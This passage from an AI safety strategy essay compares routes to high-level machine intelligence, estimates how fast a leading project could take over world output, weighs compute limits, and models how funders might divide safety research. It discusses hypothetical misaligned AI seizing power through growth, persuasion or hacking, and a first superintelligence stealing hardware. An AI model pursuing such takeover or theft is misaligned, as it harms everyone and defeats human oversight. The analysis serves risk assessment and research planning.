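Respondents to a survey by Kilian and colleagues rated a multipolar world, in which several actors hold advanced AI, as the most likely of three outcomes. The average likelihood ratings were 0.66 for this outcome, 0.49 for a decentralised world with wide access, and 0.38 for a centralised one in which a small group or single system keeps the technology in a protected programme. Respondents thought the centralised outcome would have the largest impact. Like the ratings of paradigms, these ratings add up to more than one, so they can't be probabilities. Respondents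 also didn't rate the outcomes separately for each route, and a funder would need those ratings.

### Capital and leaks in deep learning

Scaled-up deep learning favours whoever can pay for the largest training runs. Because spending on hardware is growing faster than chips are improving, a developer whose budget stays flat falls behind quickly.

The hardware used to train a model can then run many copies of it. If a training run takes 10^28 operations and lasts 100 days, the data centre must perform about 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second. If a copy working at human speed needs 10^15 operations a second, as in Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, the data centre can run more than a million copies when training ends. Someone who steals the model's parameters but has only a thousandth of the hardware can run equally capable copies, but only about a thousandth as many.

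This advantage shrinks as knowledge spreads between developers. Much of the method is public, staff move between companies, and developers can train a new model on the outputs of a better one. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by months rather than years. If the lag is six months and effective compute at the frontier rises tenfold a year, an open model has roughly a third of the effective compute of the best closed one. That gap is a serious commercial disadvantage, but it is small by the standards of most large engineering projects.

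The cost of matching an old model also falls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the required computation to a third each year and that hardware improves 1.5-fold. At those rates, the price of a given ability drops by a factor of 4.5 each year, so matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $540,000 in five years. A few developers could therefore hold the most advanced deep learning models while many others hold models a few years behind. The larger group matters most if HLMI is dangerous in anyone's hands, while the leading developers matter most if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else.

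How far the leader pulls away depends on what AI can improve by itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops:

- AI writes better AI software, with a delay of about three months for training a new model.
- AI designs better chips, which factories then need many months to produce.
- AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years.

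If the software loop alone can drive an explosion, power goes to whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. Forethought thinks a single company could get far ahead. If progress also needs better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence because they control parts of the supply chain. If it needs new factories too, power spreads to miners, builders and energy producers, and countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, have a larger role.

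Forethought roughly estimates a 50% chance that, once AI has taken over AI research, progress would accelerate from the software feedback loop alone. The estimate rises to 75% if chip design is included, and to 90% if chip production is as well. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation. Even a funder who was certain that current deep learning would produce HLMI would therefore not know whether one company could control it or whether it would depend on much of the world's industry.

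### Byrnes's small team

Byrnes expects capital to matter much less. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he forecasts that a small group will use a new, brain-like algorithm and a few chips to reach superintelligence, with almost no warning. He thinks the method must be fairly simple, because the design of the brain fits into a rather small genome. People with brains of that design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had selected for.

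Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system from scratch to human level, with about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. A thousandth of GPT-4's training is about 2 × 10^22 operations, which is a thirtieth of what a human brain performs during an upbringing, on Carlsmith's central estimate. Byrnes's guess can therefore be right only if the brain computes much less than Carlsmith thinks or the machine learns more from each operation than the brain does.

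Byrnes also thinks that once the new algorithm does anything that looks clearly relevant to AGI, it will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, and that this would take at most about two years. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes attributes the difference to the fact that language models became useful early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in board games. He therefore expects that its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems by the time it did impressive intellectual work.

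This forecast is hard to classify as concentrated or distributed. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is known, but the first to do so might already have won. He uses the term "free energy" for unexploited opportunities, such as computers that a clever enough attacker could take over. Weaker AI systems can't use up opportunities that only a superintelligence can recognise, so he thinks even five years of widespread, mediocre AGI would not protect the world from the first excellent AGI.

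In the longest reply to his post, a commenter accepts that a better paradigm might exist but disputes the order of events. The commenter argues that a weaker version should come first, and that developers would probably combine it with language models. It would also become useful on huge clusters before anyone could run it cheaply. The commenter expects that, more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. In that case the companies with data centres would still have advanced AI first.

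The commenter also doubts that a simple idea leads to quick results. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to develop. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from the level of a skilled Go player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman level, 7.5 above. For AI in general, the commenter expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation around the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

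Byrnes replies that something specific would have to slow progress down, and he can't see what it would be. He argues that once people understand the brain's method in outline, they could consult 100,000 neuroscience papers for any missing details. The commenter thinks the delay would come from the slow work of making an algorithm a thousand times more efficient, and the history of deep learning better supports this view. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but he suggests nuclear chain reactions and Bitcoin as possible exceptions.

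Byrnes still thinks a new paradigm is needed. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he had stopped predicting that language models would "plateau", because they can keep improving in some ways and still never match the brain in others. He also admitted that he would have underestimated them if forced to guess earlier. A small team seems less likely than a large company to build advanced AI first, but that outcome would be hard to anticipate.

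If language models discovered the algorithm that is cheap to train, the companies that run the most of them would probably have it first. Byrnes doubts that language models will discover it and expects them to remain a helpful research tool. A company could also learn of an outside discovery and use its data centres to run a million copies of the resulting AI while the inventors ran ten. A low training cost gives many people a chance to be first, but hardware still determines how much each of them can do with the result.

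### Emulations and AI services

The first emulation of a human brain would need expensive scanners and years of neuroscience, so few projects could attempt it. Once it existed, the scan would be a file, and whoever held it could make as many copies of a skilled worker as their hardware allowed, without paying for another scan or more training. Someone who stole the file could do the same without understanding any of the science. But they couldn't easily improve the emulation, and they would need their own scanner to emulate anyone else.

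The hardware an emulation needs also affects who could run one. The imaginary data centre above could run a million emulations at 10^15 operations a second each, but only about a thousand if simulating the chemistry inside brain cells raised the requirement to 10^18. In the second case, a stolen scan would be of little use to anyone without a large data centre.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a world with many specialised AI services and no single dominant machine. Some services translate, others design, and others do AI research and develop new services. AI would then improve through a distributed system of tools, with no special role for an agent that rewrites itself. If somebody built such an agent, it would enter a world that already had superintelligent services to compete with it and keep it in check.

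Drexler's picture fits MTAIR's definition of HLMI, which allows a collection of specialised programs. It concerns how people organise AI systems, not how the systems learn, so current deep learning could produce all the services. Even with ability spread over many systems, one company could own the translator, the designer and the service that develops new services. Drexler argues that pooling the experience of many machines, as with self-driving cars, speeds up learning and spreads its cost over more users. That would favour the company with the most users.

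The table compares the routes. The entries are judgements, and the row for brain-like AGI follows Byrnes's forecast.

| Route | Cost of the first system | Cost of copies | Leaks and rediscovery | Leader's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current deep learning | Very high, then falls quickly | Low compared with training | Rivals follow within months | Moderate, unless AI software improves itself |
| Brain-like AGI | Very low in chips, unknown in ideas | Very low | Easy to repeat once known | Possibly extreme |
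| Whole brain emulation | Very high, mostly for scanning and science | Depends on how much detail matters | A scan is easy to copy, the science is not | A large jump at completion |
| Statistical-symbolic hybrids | Uncertain, but high if they need large networks | Probably low | Written rules are easy to copy | Slower if people must write the rules |

No route leads to concentration in every column of the table. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of concentrated HLMI is 50% under deep learning and 70% under all other routes. Lowering the probability of the deep learning route from 60% to 40% then raises the overall chance of concentration only from 58% to 62%. The leader's pace could easily make a larger difference within a single route.

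### How long an economic takeover takes

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one project or coalition to overcome all opposition. In MTAIR, the first project to build HLMI might gain this advantage before any rival has HLMI, one of several projects might outgrow the others, or several might form a coalition. Governments, laws and other AI projects could prevent any of these.

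Nobody knows how large the lead must be. MTAIR's cautious case is an "economic takeover", in which a project attacks nobody and manipulates nobody, but simply grows until it produces more than half of world output. Suppose its present share is s, its output grows at rate g, and everyone else's grows at rate r. After t years, the ratio of its output to the rest is

s/(1 − s) × e^((g − r)t)

and it passes half of the total when the ratio reaches 1, after

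t = ln((1 − s)/s) ÷ (g − r)

years. With s at 0.1%, or a little over $100 billion a year, the logarithm is 6.9. Output that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of 0.69, so with r at 3% the takeover takes 6.9 ÷ 0.66, or about 10 years.

| Project's output doubles every | Time to half of world output from 0.1% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 10.4 years | 6.9 years |
| Quarter | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
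| Month | 10 months | 7 months |

A project that starts at 0.1% has to double about ten times relative to everyone else. Starting at 1% would save only about three of those doublings, so the project's growth rate matters much more than its starting size.

MTAIR counts the takeover as successful if the project's lead over its rivals lasts longer than this. Current leads are months long. To finish within a six-month lead, a project starting at 0.1% would have to double its output every 18 days. MTAIR's members take such speeds seriously because a simple extrapolation from the agricultural and industrial revolutions suggests that, after the next such revolution, the economy could double in days to weeks. But Forethought estimates delays of months for chips and years for factories, so it is hard to see how any project could start at that pace.

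Rivals on the same path are a further obstacle. Suppose several competitors are each six months behind the leader and grow just as fast. If output doubles yearly, the leader is only 1.4 times as large as each of them, and two competitors are enough to keep it below half of world output forever. It takes four competitors if output doubles quarterly, and 64 if it doubles monthly. A short lead therefore matters much more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

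The calculation also assumes that the project can keep growing while it depends on others for customers, energy and chips, even though they could raise prices or refuse to deal with it. But a project might need far less than half of world output. MTAIR's members mention that Hitler took over Germany mostly by manipulating its politics, without first owning half of its economy. An HLMI that was good at persuasion or hacking might win in the same way, so the times in the table are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Going by these times, present leads are too short for a purely economic takeover at ordinary speeds, but a quicker takeover by other means is still possible.

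### Different failures, different safety work

If one project gains a decisive advantage, a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The HLMI might be misaligned, or it might obey people who want to rule everyone else. Better alignment helps with the first danger but can make the second worse, because HLMI that reliably follows orders is more useful to a tyrant. Safety work for this outcome has to include checks on the owners as well as on the HLMI.

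MTAIR describes three ways to lose control when nobody has such an advantage. Many systems could pursue slightly wrong goals until civilisation is irreversibly off course. Misaligned systems with different owners could seek influence and together take power from people. Or competition could destroy most of what people value even if every machine does what its owner wants, for example if each company must give up another safeguard to survive. Technical alignment would not prevent that last failure. Preventing it calls for agreements between competitors and ways to enforce them.

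The number of developers also changes which safety methods are practical. Assuming developers decide independently, if five projects each have a 95% chance of adopting a method, there is a 77% chance that all five adopt it. With 1,000 developers who are each 99.9% likely to adopt it, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. A few rich companies could afford expensive oversight, and a researcher could help each of them install it. For thousands of developers, a method has to be cheap and easy to use, and some protection, such as verified software, has to work without their cooperation.

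In Byrnes's forecast, any of a great many small groups could build advanced AI, so nobody knows whom to advise, yet the first to succeed could gain a decisive advantage. He concludes that researchers need to prepare alignment methods and testing procedures while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant. This work would have to be public and simple enough for a small team without a safety department to use, so a monitoring system that only a large AI company can run would not help.

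### When limits on compute stop working

Hardware is easier to control than ideas because few companies make the best chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments could require developers to report big training runs, or could ban such runs. The international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want relies on such controls. On the deep learning route, these controls apply to computing power, the main thing that separates the leading developers from everyone else.

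Limits on computation weaken with time even there. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that now needs ten times the permitted amount would fit under a fixed limit in about two years. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would affect more ordinary users, and eventually the limit would cover hardware that universities and small companies already own.

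Such limits could fail from the start if advanced AI took little computation to train. A rule for training runs above 10^25 operations would not cover a system that needed 2 × 10^22, which is 500 times fewer. Byrnes thinks knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run helps governments only marginally, because the important work is in small experiments that researchers publish openly. He considers regulation of those experiments too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against language models help people working on a replacement deflect criticism, since they can truthfully say that they don't like language models either.

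If the commenter who replied to Byrnes is right, watching data centres would still give useful warning, because the new paradigm would first become powerful on a large cluster. Limiting the total number of chips would also restrict how many copies of the system a small team could run after its discovery. Byrnes, however, expects the world to have enough chips by then for hundreds of millions of human-level systems, and thinks the first superintelligence could steal what it needs. The value of compute limits, like that of any safety agenda, therefore depends on the route to HLMI. They are most useful if HLMI needs enormous training runs, and the case for them weakens with any evidence that a small machine could learn as efficiently as a person.

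## Dividing research effort when the route is uncertain

A funder who has a probability for each route and an estimate of carry-over still needs a rule for turning them into a budget. Four rules are common: back the likeliest route, back the route that leaves the least time, back what others neglect, or cover all of them. These rules often lead to different budgets, and the third requires knowing what other people already work on.

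### Where safety effort goes now

The most detailed count of researchers is in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual review by the consultancy Arb Research. It gives a rough number of full-time researchers for most agendas. The last column of the table is a judgement about what each agenda assumes.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting a model by training on its outputs) | More than 500 "in some sense" | Current deep learning |
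| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | Current deep learning |
| Safeguards, such as classifiers that block harmful requests | More than 100 | Current deep learning |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 10–100 | Current deep learning |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 | Meant for any route |
| High-actuation spaces | 1–10 | Meant for any route |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | Brain-like AGI |
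| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory covering both people and AI) | 3 | Meant for any route |

The people working on "high-actuation spaces" expect probes and steering to fail if later AI runs on something other than today's hardware, such as a neuromorphic system, and want to describe a machine's goals in terms that don't depend on what it is made of. Arb names eight people under agent foundations, without estimating a total, and only Byrnes under brain-like AGI. It lists nothing on whole brain emulation or statistical-symbolic hybrids under its headings for theory and for safety by construction.

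These numbers are very rough. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. According to the review's *Methodology* page, they used only public information from the year to November 2025, and the same person can appear under several agendas, so the estimates can't be added together to get a total for the field. A language model did some of the early sorting and systematically missed things. The field also grows by about 20% a year.

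The largest figure, 500 people, is the hardest to interpret because the teams that train a language model to behave well also train it to be useful. But even if only a fifth of them do safety work, that fifth outnumbers the researchers on brain-like AGI by at least twenty to one. A separate tally by organisation, based mostly on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, found only about 620 technical safety researchers in the whole field in 2025.

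Conference papers show a similar imbalance. A language model classified papers from three leading machine learning conferences by title and abstract. It labeled 2,328 papers accepted between 2019 and mid-2026 as AI safety, including 657 on interpretability and 27 (about 1%) on agent foundations. Theorists often publish on forums instead, so the 1% probably understates their share.

Funders' published priorities also favour current deep learning. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for 21 research areas, nearly all concerning language models. The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted some techniques that would still work far beyond human level, and thought these would need fundamental research. Yet it set a high bar for "new moonshots" with that aim, and for conceptual work and more transparent architectures. Open Philanthropy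 said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the objectively most important ones. The bias matters because 120 of the same 2,328 papers credit Open Philanthropy, while ten credit the next most credited philanthropic funder.

The 2026 statements are similar. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered grants that could reach $5 million or more for work on risks from "frontier AI systems". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out an international research agenda for assessing risk, building safer systems, controlling them and making society more resilient. It does not rank this research by the route to HLMI.

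### Four rules

A simple rule is to fund safety research on the most likely route to high-level machine intelligence, which is currently deep learning. Under this rule, the thousandth safety researcher has as much reason to work on deep learning as the first, because the rule doesn't account for how much work others have already done.

Like Christiano's priority argument, backing the route that leaves the least time gives more weight to the cases in which today's research matters most. In the made-up forecast used earlier, deep learning comes first in 52% of cases. If today's research counts fully for HLMI that arrives within five years, half for HLMI that arrives in the ten years after that, and a tenth for anything later, deep learning's share of the total weight is 70%. But urgency is a reason to fund only work that can finish in time. "Least time" is also ambiguous, because it could mean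 the time before HLMI arrives or the time researchers have with a working system. Brain-like AGI may arrive late, but if Byrnes is right that superintelligence would follow within about two years of the first relevant system, researchers on that route will have less time with a working system than language model researchers have already had.

Neglect matters because the first few researchers can take the best questions. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a training placement at the funder, lists write-ups on importance, neglectedness and tractability among a trainee's tasks. But neglect alone doesn't justify working on an agenda, because there may be a good reason nobody does. The safety of simulated animal evolution is one example.

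Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) rejects a similar argument about neglect. Some people plan for an intelligence explosion that arrives before AI has changed much else, partly because few others would be ready for it. Forethought's researchers agree that this could give early work unusual influence, but doubt that people are in a good position to help. They suspect the scenario gets too much attention because it is easy to picture. Funders considering a neglected route should also ask whether there is useful work to do on it now, and whether they like it mainly because they can imagine it.

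Byrnes favours covering more than one route. He calls his agenda a cousin of prosaic alignment and doubts that the relative odds matter much for the decision, writing that "we should just do both". Doing both protects the field if it is confidently wrong about the route, but leaves open how much effort each should get. Few people want equal shares, which would give emulation as much money as deep learning.

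### An example with diminishing returns

A small calculation can combine probability and neglect. Let deep learning have a 0.7 chance of producing HLMI first and receive 95% of safety effort, while a second route has a 0.2 chance and receives 4%. The calculation leaves out the remaining routes and the last 1% of effort. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort on a route adds the same value:

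value = 0.7 × ln(D) + 0.2 × ln(B)

The next unit of effort on a route is worth the route's probability divided by the effort it already gets. That is 0.2 ÷ 0.04, or 5.0, for the second route and 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74, for deep learning. The next unit therefore looks almost seven times as valuable on the second route.

With a carry-over of c, each unit of deep learning work also counts as c units on the second route:

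value = 0.7 × ln(D) + 0.2 × ln(B + cD)

If c is 30%, the second route already benefits from 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.325, so it is far less neglected than it appeared. The next unit spent there is worth 0.2 ÷ 0.325, or 0.62. A unit spent on deep learning is worth its original 0.74 plus 30% of 0.62, or 0.92. Deep learning is now the better use of the next unit, which reverses the earlier advice even though the probabilities and the number of researchers are the same.

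The last column below shows what share of all effort the second route should get if the field could divide everything afresh.

| Carry-over | Next unit on second route | Next unit on deep learning | Best share for second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 0.74 | 22% |
| 5% | 2.29 | 0.85 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.48 | 0.88 | 13% |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.91 | 3% |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0% |

The advice is sensitive to the carry-over estimate. It changes at 19%, and the central guess for routes outside deep learning was 20%, within a range of 5% to 35%.

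However, overestimating carry-over does more harm than underestimating it. If carry-over is 5%, a unit given to deep learning achieves 1.4 less than it would on the second route. If it is 35%, a unit given to the second route achieves 0.4 less than it would on deep learning. For a funder who considers 5%, 20% and 35% equally likely, the next unit averages 1.23 on the second route and 0.90 on deep learning, and the best share for the second route is about 9%. This uncertainty is therefore a reason to put somewhat more into the second route than the central guess suggests.

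These shares are for the whole field. A funder who controls 1% of all effort can raise the second route only from 4% to 5%. Without carry-over, the next unit there would still be worth 4.0, so she should put her whole budget into it and leave deep learning to others. Covering several routes makes sense for the field, but a small funder who copies the field's ideal division mostly adds to work already being done.

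### Which inputs matter most

Carry-over affects the advice most. Without it, the second route would still deserve the next unit of effort if its probability were only 4% and deep learning's were 86%. With a carry-over of 30%, the second route would deserve that unit only if its probability rose to 30% and deep learning's fell to 60%.

The number of researchers on each route matters mainly when carry-over is low. Once carry-over exceeds 22%, deep learning should get the next unit of effort even if nobody works on the second route, because work on deep learning already supplies so much of what that route needs. If the second route is brain-like AGI, its real share of effort is probably below 1%. At 1%, the next unit would be worth 20 without carry-over.

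Carry-over in the other direction has a modest effect. If research on each route is equally useful for the other, the advice changes at 25% instead of 19%.

The weakest assumption is that work carried over from deep learning can replace any work on the second route, since some problems may be out of its reach. Suppose half the value of safety work on the second route depends on a problem that deep learning research never touches, such as how to write a reward function that produces kindness, and all the route's own researchers work on it. Even with 30% carry-over for the other half, the next unit of effort on that problem is worth 0.1 ÷ 0.04, or 2.5, compared with 0.84 for deep learning. A funder would therefore do better to look for the problems on a second route that language model research is least likely to solve, as another interpretability project aimed loosely at brain-like AGI would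 add little.

The logarithmic formula also overstates the value of the first researcher on a route. Without carry-over, it gives infinite value to the first unit of effort on a route nobody else is working on, but one person working on the safety of emulations might achieve nothing useful until scanning improves. A project may need a minimum team, a machine to test or a well-defined question before its returns start to diminish.

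### Later researchers and AI labour

If a route is decades away, people can work on it later. Forethought makes this argument about successive changes that AI brings to society, and it also applies to routes. Only people alive before the first change can prepare for it, but later researchers can prepare for later changes. There will probably be more of them, and they will know more about what is coming. In the example, without carry-over, later work would have to replace about 85% of the value of today's work on the second route before deep learning became the better choice. With a carry-over of 10%, it would have to replace only 45%.

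AI systems may do much of that later work. Forethought warns that early research on a later problem could be "swamped" once AI can do the same research in huge quantities. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to verify the results. Both points favour making deep learning systems trustworthy first, because their later research on brain-like AGI or emulations will be only as reliable as the systems themselves.

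Some work on a later route should still start now. A study of whether an animal's temperament survives years of change takes years, however many AI researchers are available. Someone also has to define the problem well enough to recognise a good answer, which may take a few people a long time. Forethought accepts that some later changes need early preparation. Its argument for leaving work to later researchers is weakest for a route that could arrive with little warning, because they may never get the chance to do it.

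### Safety research that speeds up a route

The example treats the probability of each route as fixed, but safety research can change these probabilities. Preference learning, for instance, helped turn language models into popular products. Understanding the brain's learning algorithm well enough to make it safe could also help someone build it. Byrnes knows one person who works on building brain-like AGI because they believe it would be easier to align. He sees the logic of this plan but doesn't endorse it.

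Arb Research estimates that about 15 people at AE Studio and elsewhere pursue a "neglected approaches" agenda, which seeks methods that improve both safety and ability. Such a method has the great advantage that companies have a strong reason to adopt it, but they would also use it to build more capable systems sooner.

The effect could cancel a grant's benefit, as in this example with invented numbers. HLMI goes well 50% of the time if it comes from deep learning and 30% of the time if it comes from the second route. A grant raises the 30% to 32%. If the second route has a probability of 0.2, this adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome. But if the grant's results also shift three percentage points of probability from deep learning to the second route, the loss is 3 × (0.50 − 0.32), or 0.54 points, and the grant does net harm. The grant breaks even if the shift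 is about 2.2 points.

If the second route were safer, speeding it up would be a further benefit. Forethought suggests trying to change the order of AI developments where one order would be easier to handle. Doing this for routes to HLMI requires confidence about which route is safer. An attempt to speed up one route can also easily speed up the other, which is a concern in the argument over emulation and neuromorphic AI.

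When it is unclear which route is safer, a funder can choose safety problems whose answers give less help to people building the systems. Research on what reward a brain-like system should get probably reveals less about how to build one than research on how the cortex learns. Byrnes would also accept his agenda showing that no safe design exists. Safety researchers could then discourage work on that route and encourage alternatives, so a grant could help slow a dangerous route even if it never produces a safe machine.

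### Who can do the work

Researchers differ in how productive they would be on each route. With 30% carry-over, deep learning was worth about 1.5 times as much as the second route, so a neuroscientist who would be twice as productive on brain-like AGI should work on that. Without carry-over, an engineer would need to be nearly seven times as productive on language models to justify staying with them. Differences that large are plausible for someone who would have to learn a new field from scratch.

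Funders differ in the same way. Open Philanthropy's evaluators chose areas they knew, which is reasonable if they can't tell good proposals from bad ones elsewhere. But if every large funder hires evaluators from the same field, routes outside that field will stay neglected regardless of their merits. A funder who wants to support those routes may first have to pay someone to judge the proposals.

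### Signs that should change the split

The split should change as evidence arrives, and it is easier to be honest about what would count before seeing it.

| Sign | Direction of the change |
|---|---|
| Models get steadily better at long work that no program can check | Towards deep learning, especially agendas that can finish soon |
| Such work barely improves over three years of rapid growth in effective compute | Towards other routes and agendas meant for any route |
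| A new learning algorithm matches a neural network with far less data and computation | Quickly towards that route, and towards methods a small team can use |
| Safety tools work on a very different kind of system within weeks | Towards deep learning, because carry-over is higher than expected |
| Known tools fail on it, and redesigning them takes years | Towards work designed for the other routes |
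| Developers release models that keep learning or do most of their reasoning silently | Within deep learning, away from one-off tests and monitoring of text, and towards methods for changing or hidden internals |
| AI completes safety research that experts accept after checking it | Away from slow human projects on late routes, and towards checking AI's work |
| An emulated animal keeps the temperament of the original | Towards emulation, including protection against misuse of scans |
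| A large funder enters a neglected route | Away from that route for the next grant |
| Builders start to use a safety project's results | Away from similar projects on that route, unless it is the safer one |

Funders should rarely move much money in response to a single result. Researchers need time to learn a new field, and moving them back and forth wastes it. But funders may need to act quickly if the third sign appears, because Byrnes's forecast allows two years at most. They could keep a reserve for it and decide in advance who would test the new algorithm.

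### Common errors

Funders can count urgency twice. In the weighted forecast above, deep learning's 70% already included extra weight for early arrival, so multiplying it by an urgency factor would be wrong. The mistake is easy to spot if nobody can give the unadjusted probability behind each weight.

Another error is to use the same route probabilities for every date. Someone who does this will divide a grant for next year and a 20-year fellowship in the same proportions.

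Researchers may also overestimate how much of their work would survive a change of method. They should be able to name the part that would, such as a concept, a procedure or a piece of verified software. A vague answer like "the insights will transfer" is a bad sign, and so is a claim that the work applies to any route when every experiment, tool and planned user involves a language model.

Applicants rely too heavily on neglect when they argue mainly that few people work on a problem and say little about what the next person would do. Reviewers can ask them what they would do in the first three months. A funder makes the opposite error by treating a field's size as proof of its quality, for example by justifying a grant with a list of other funders who support the same agenda.

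Funders can test whether a portfolio is diversified by dropping one assumption, for example that models will go on writing out their reasoning, and counting the grants that would lose most of their value. If most of them would, the portfolio depends on that one assumption, even though some funders would call it diversified because its grants have different names.
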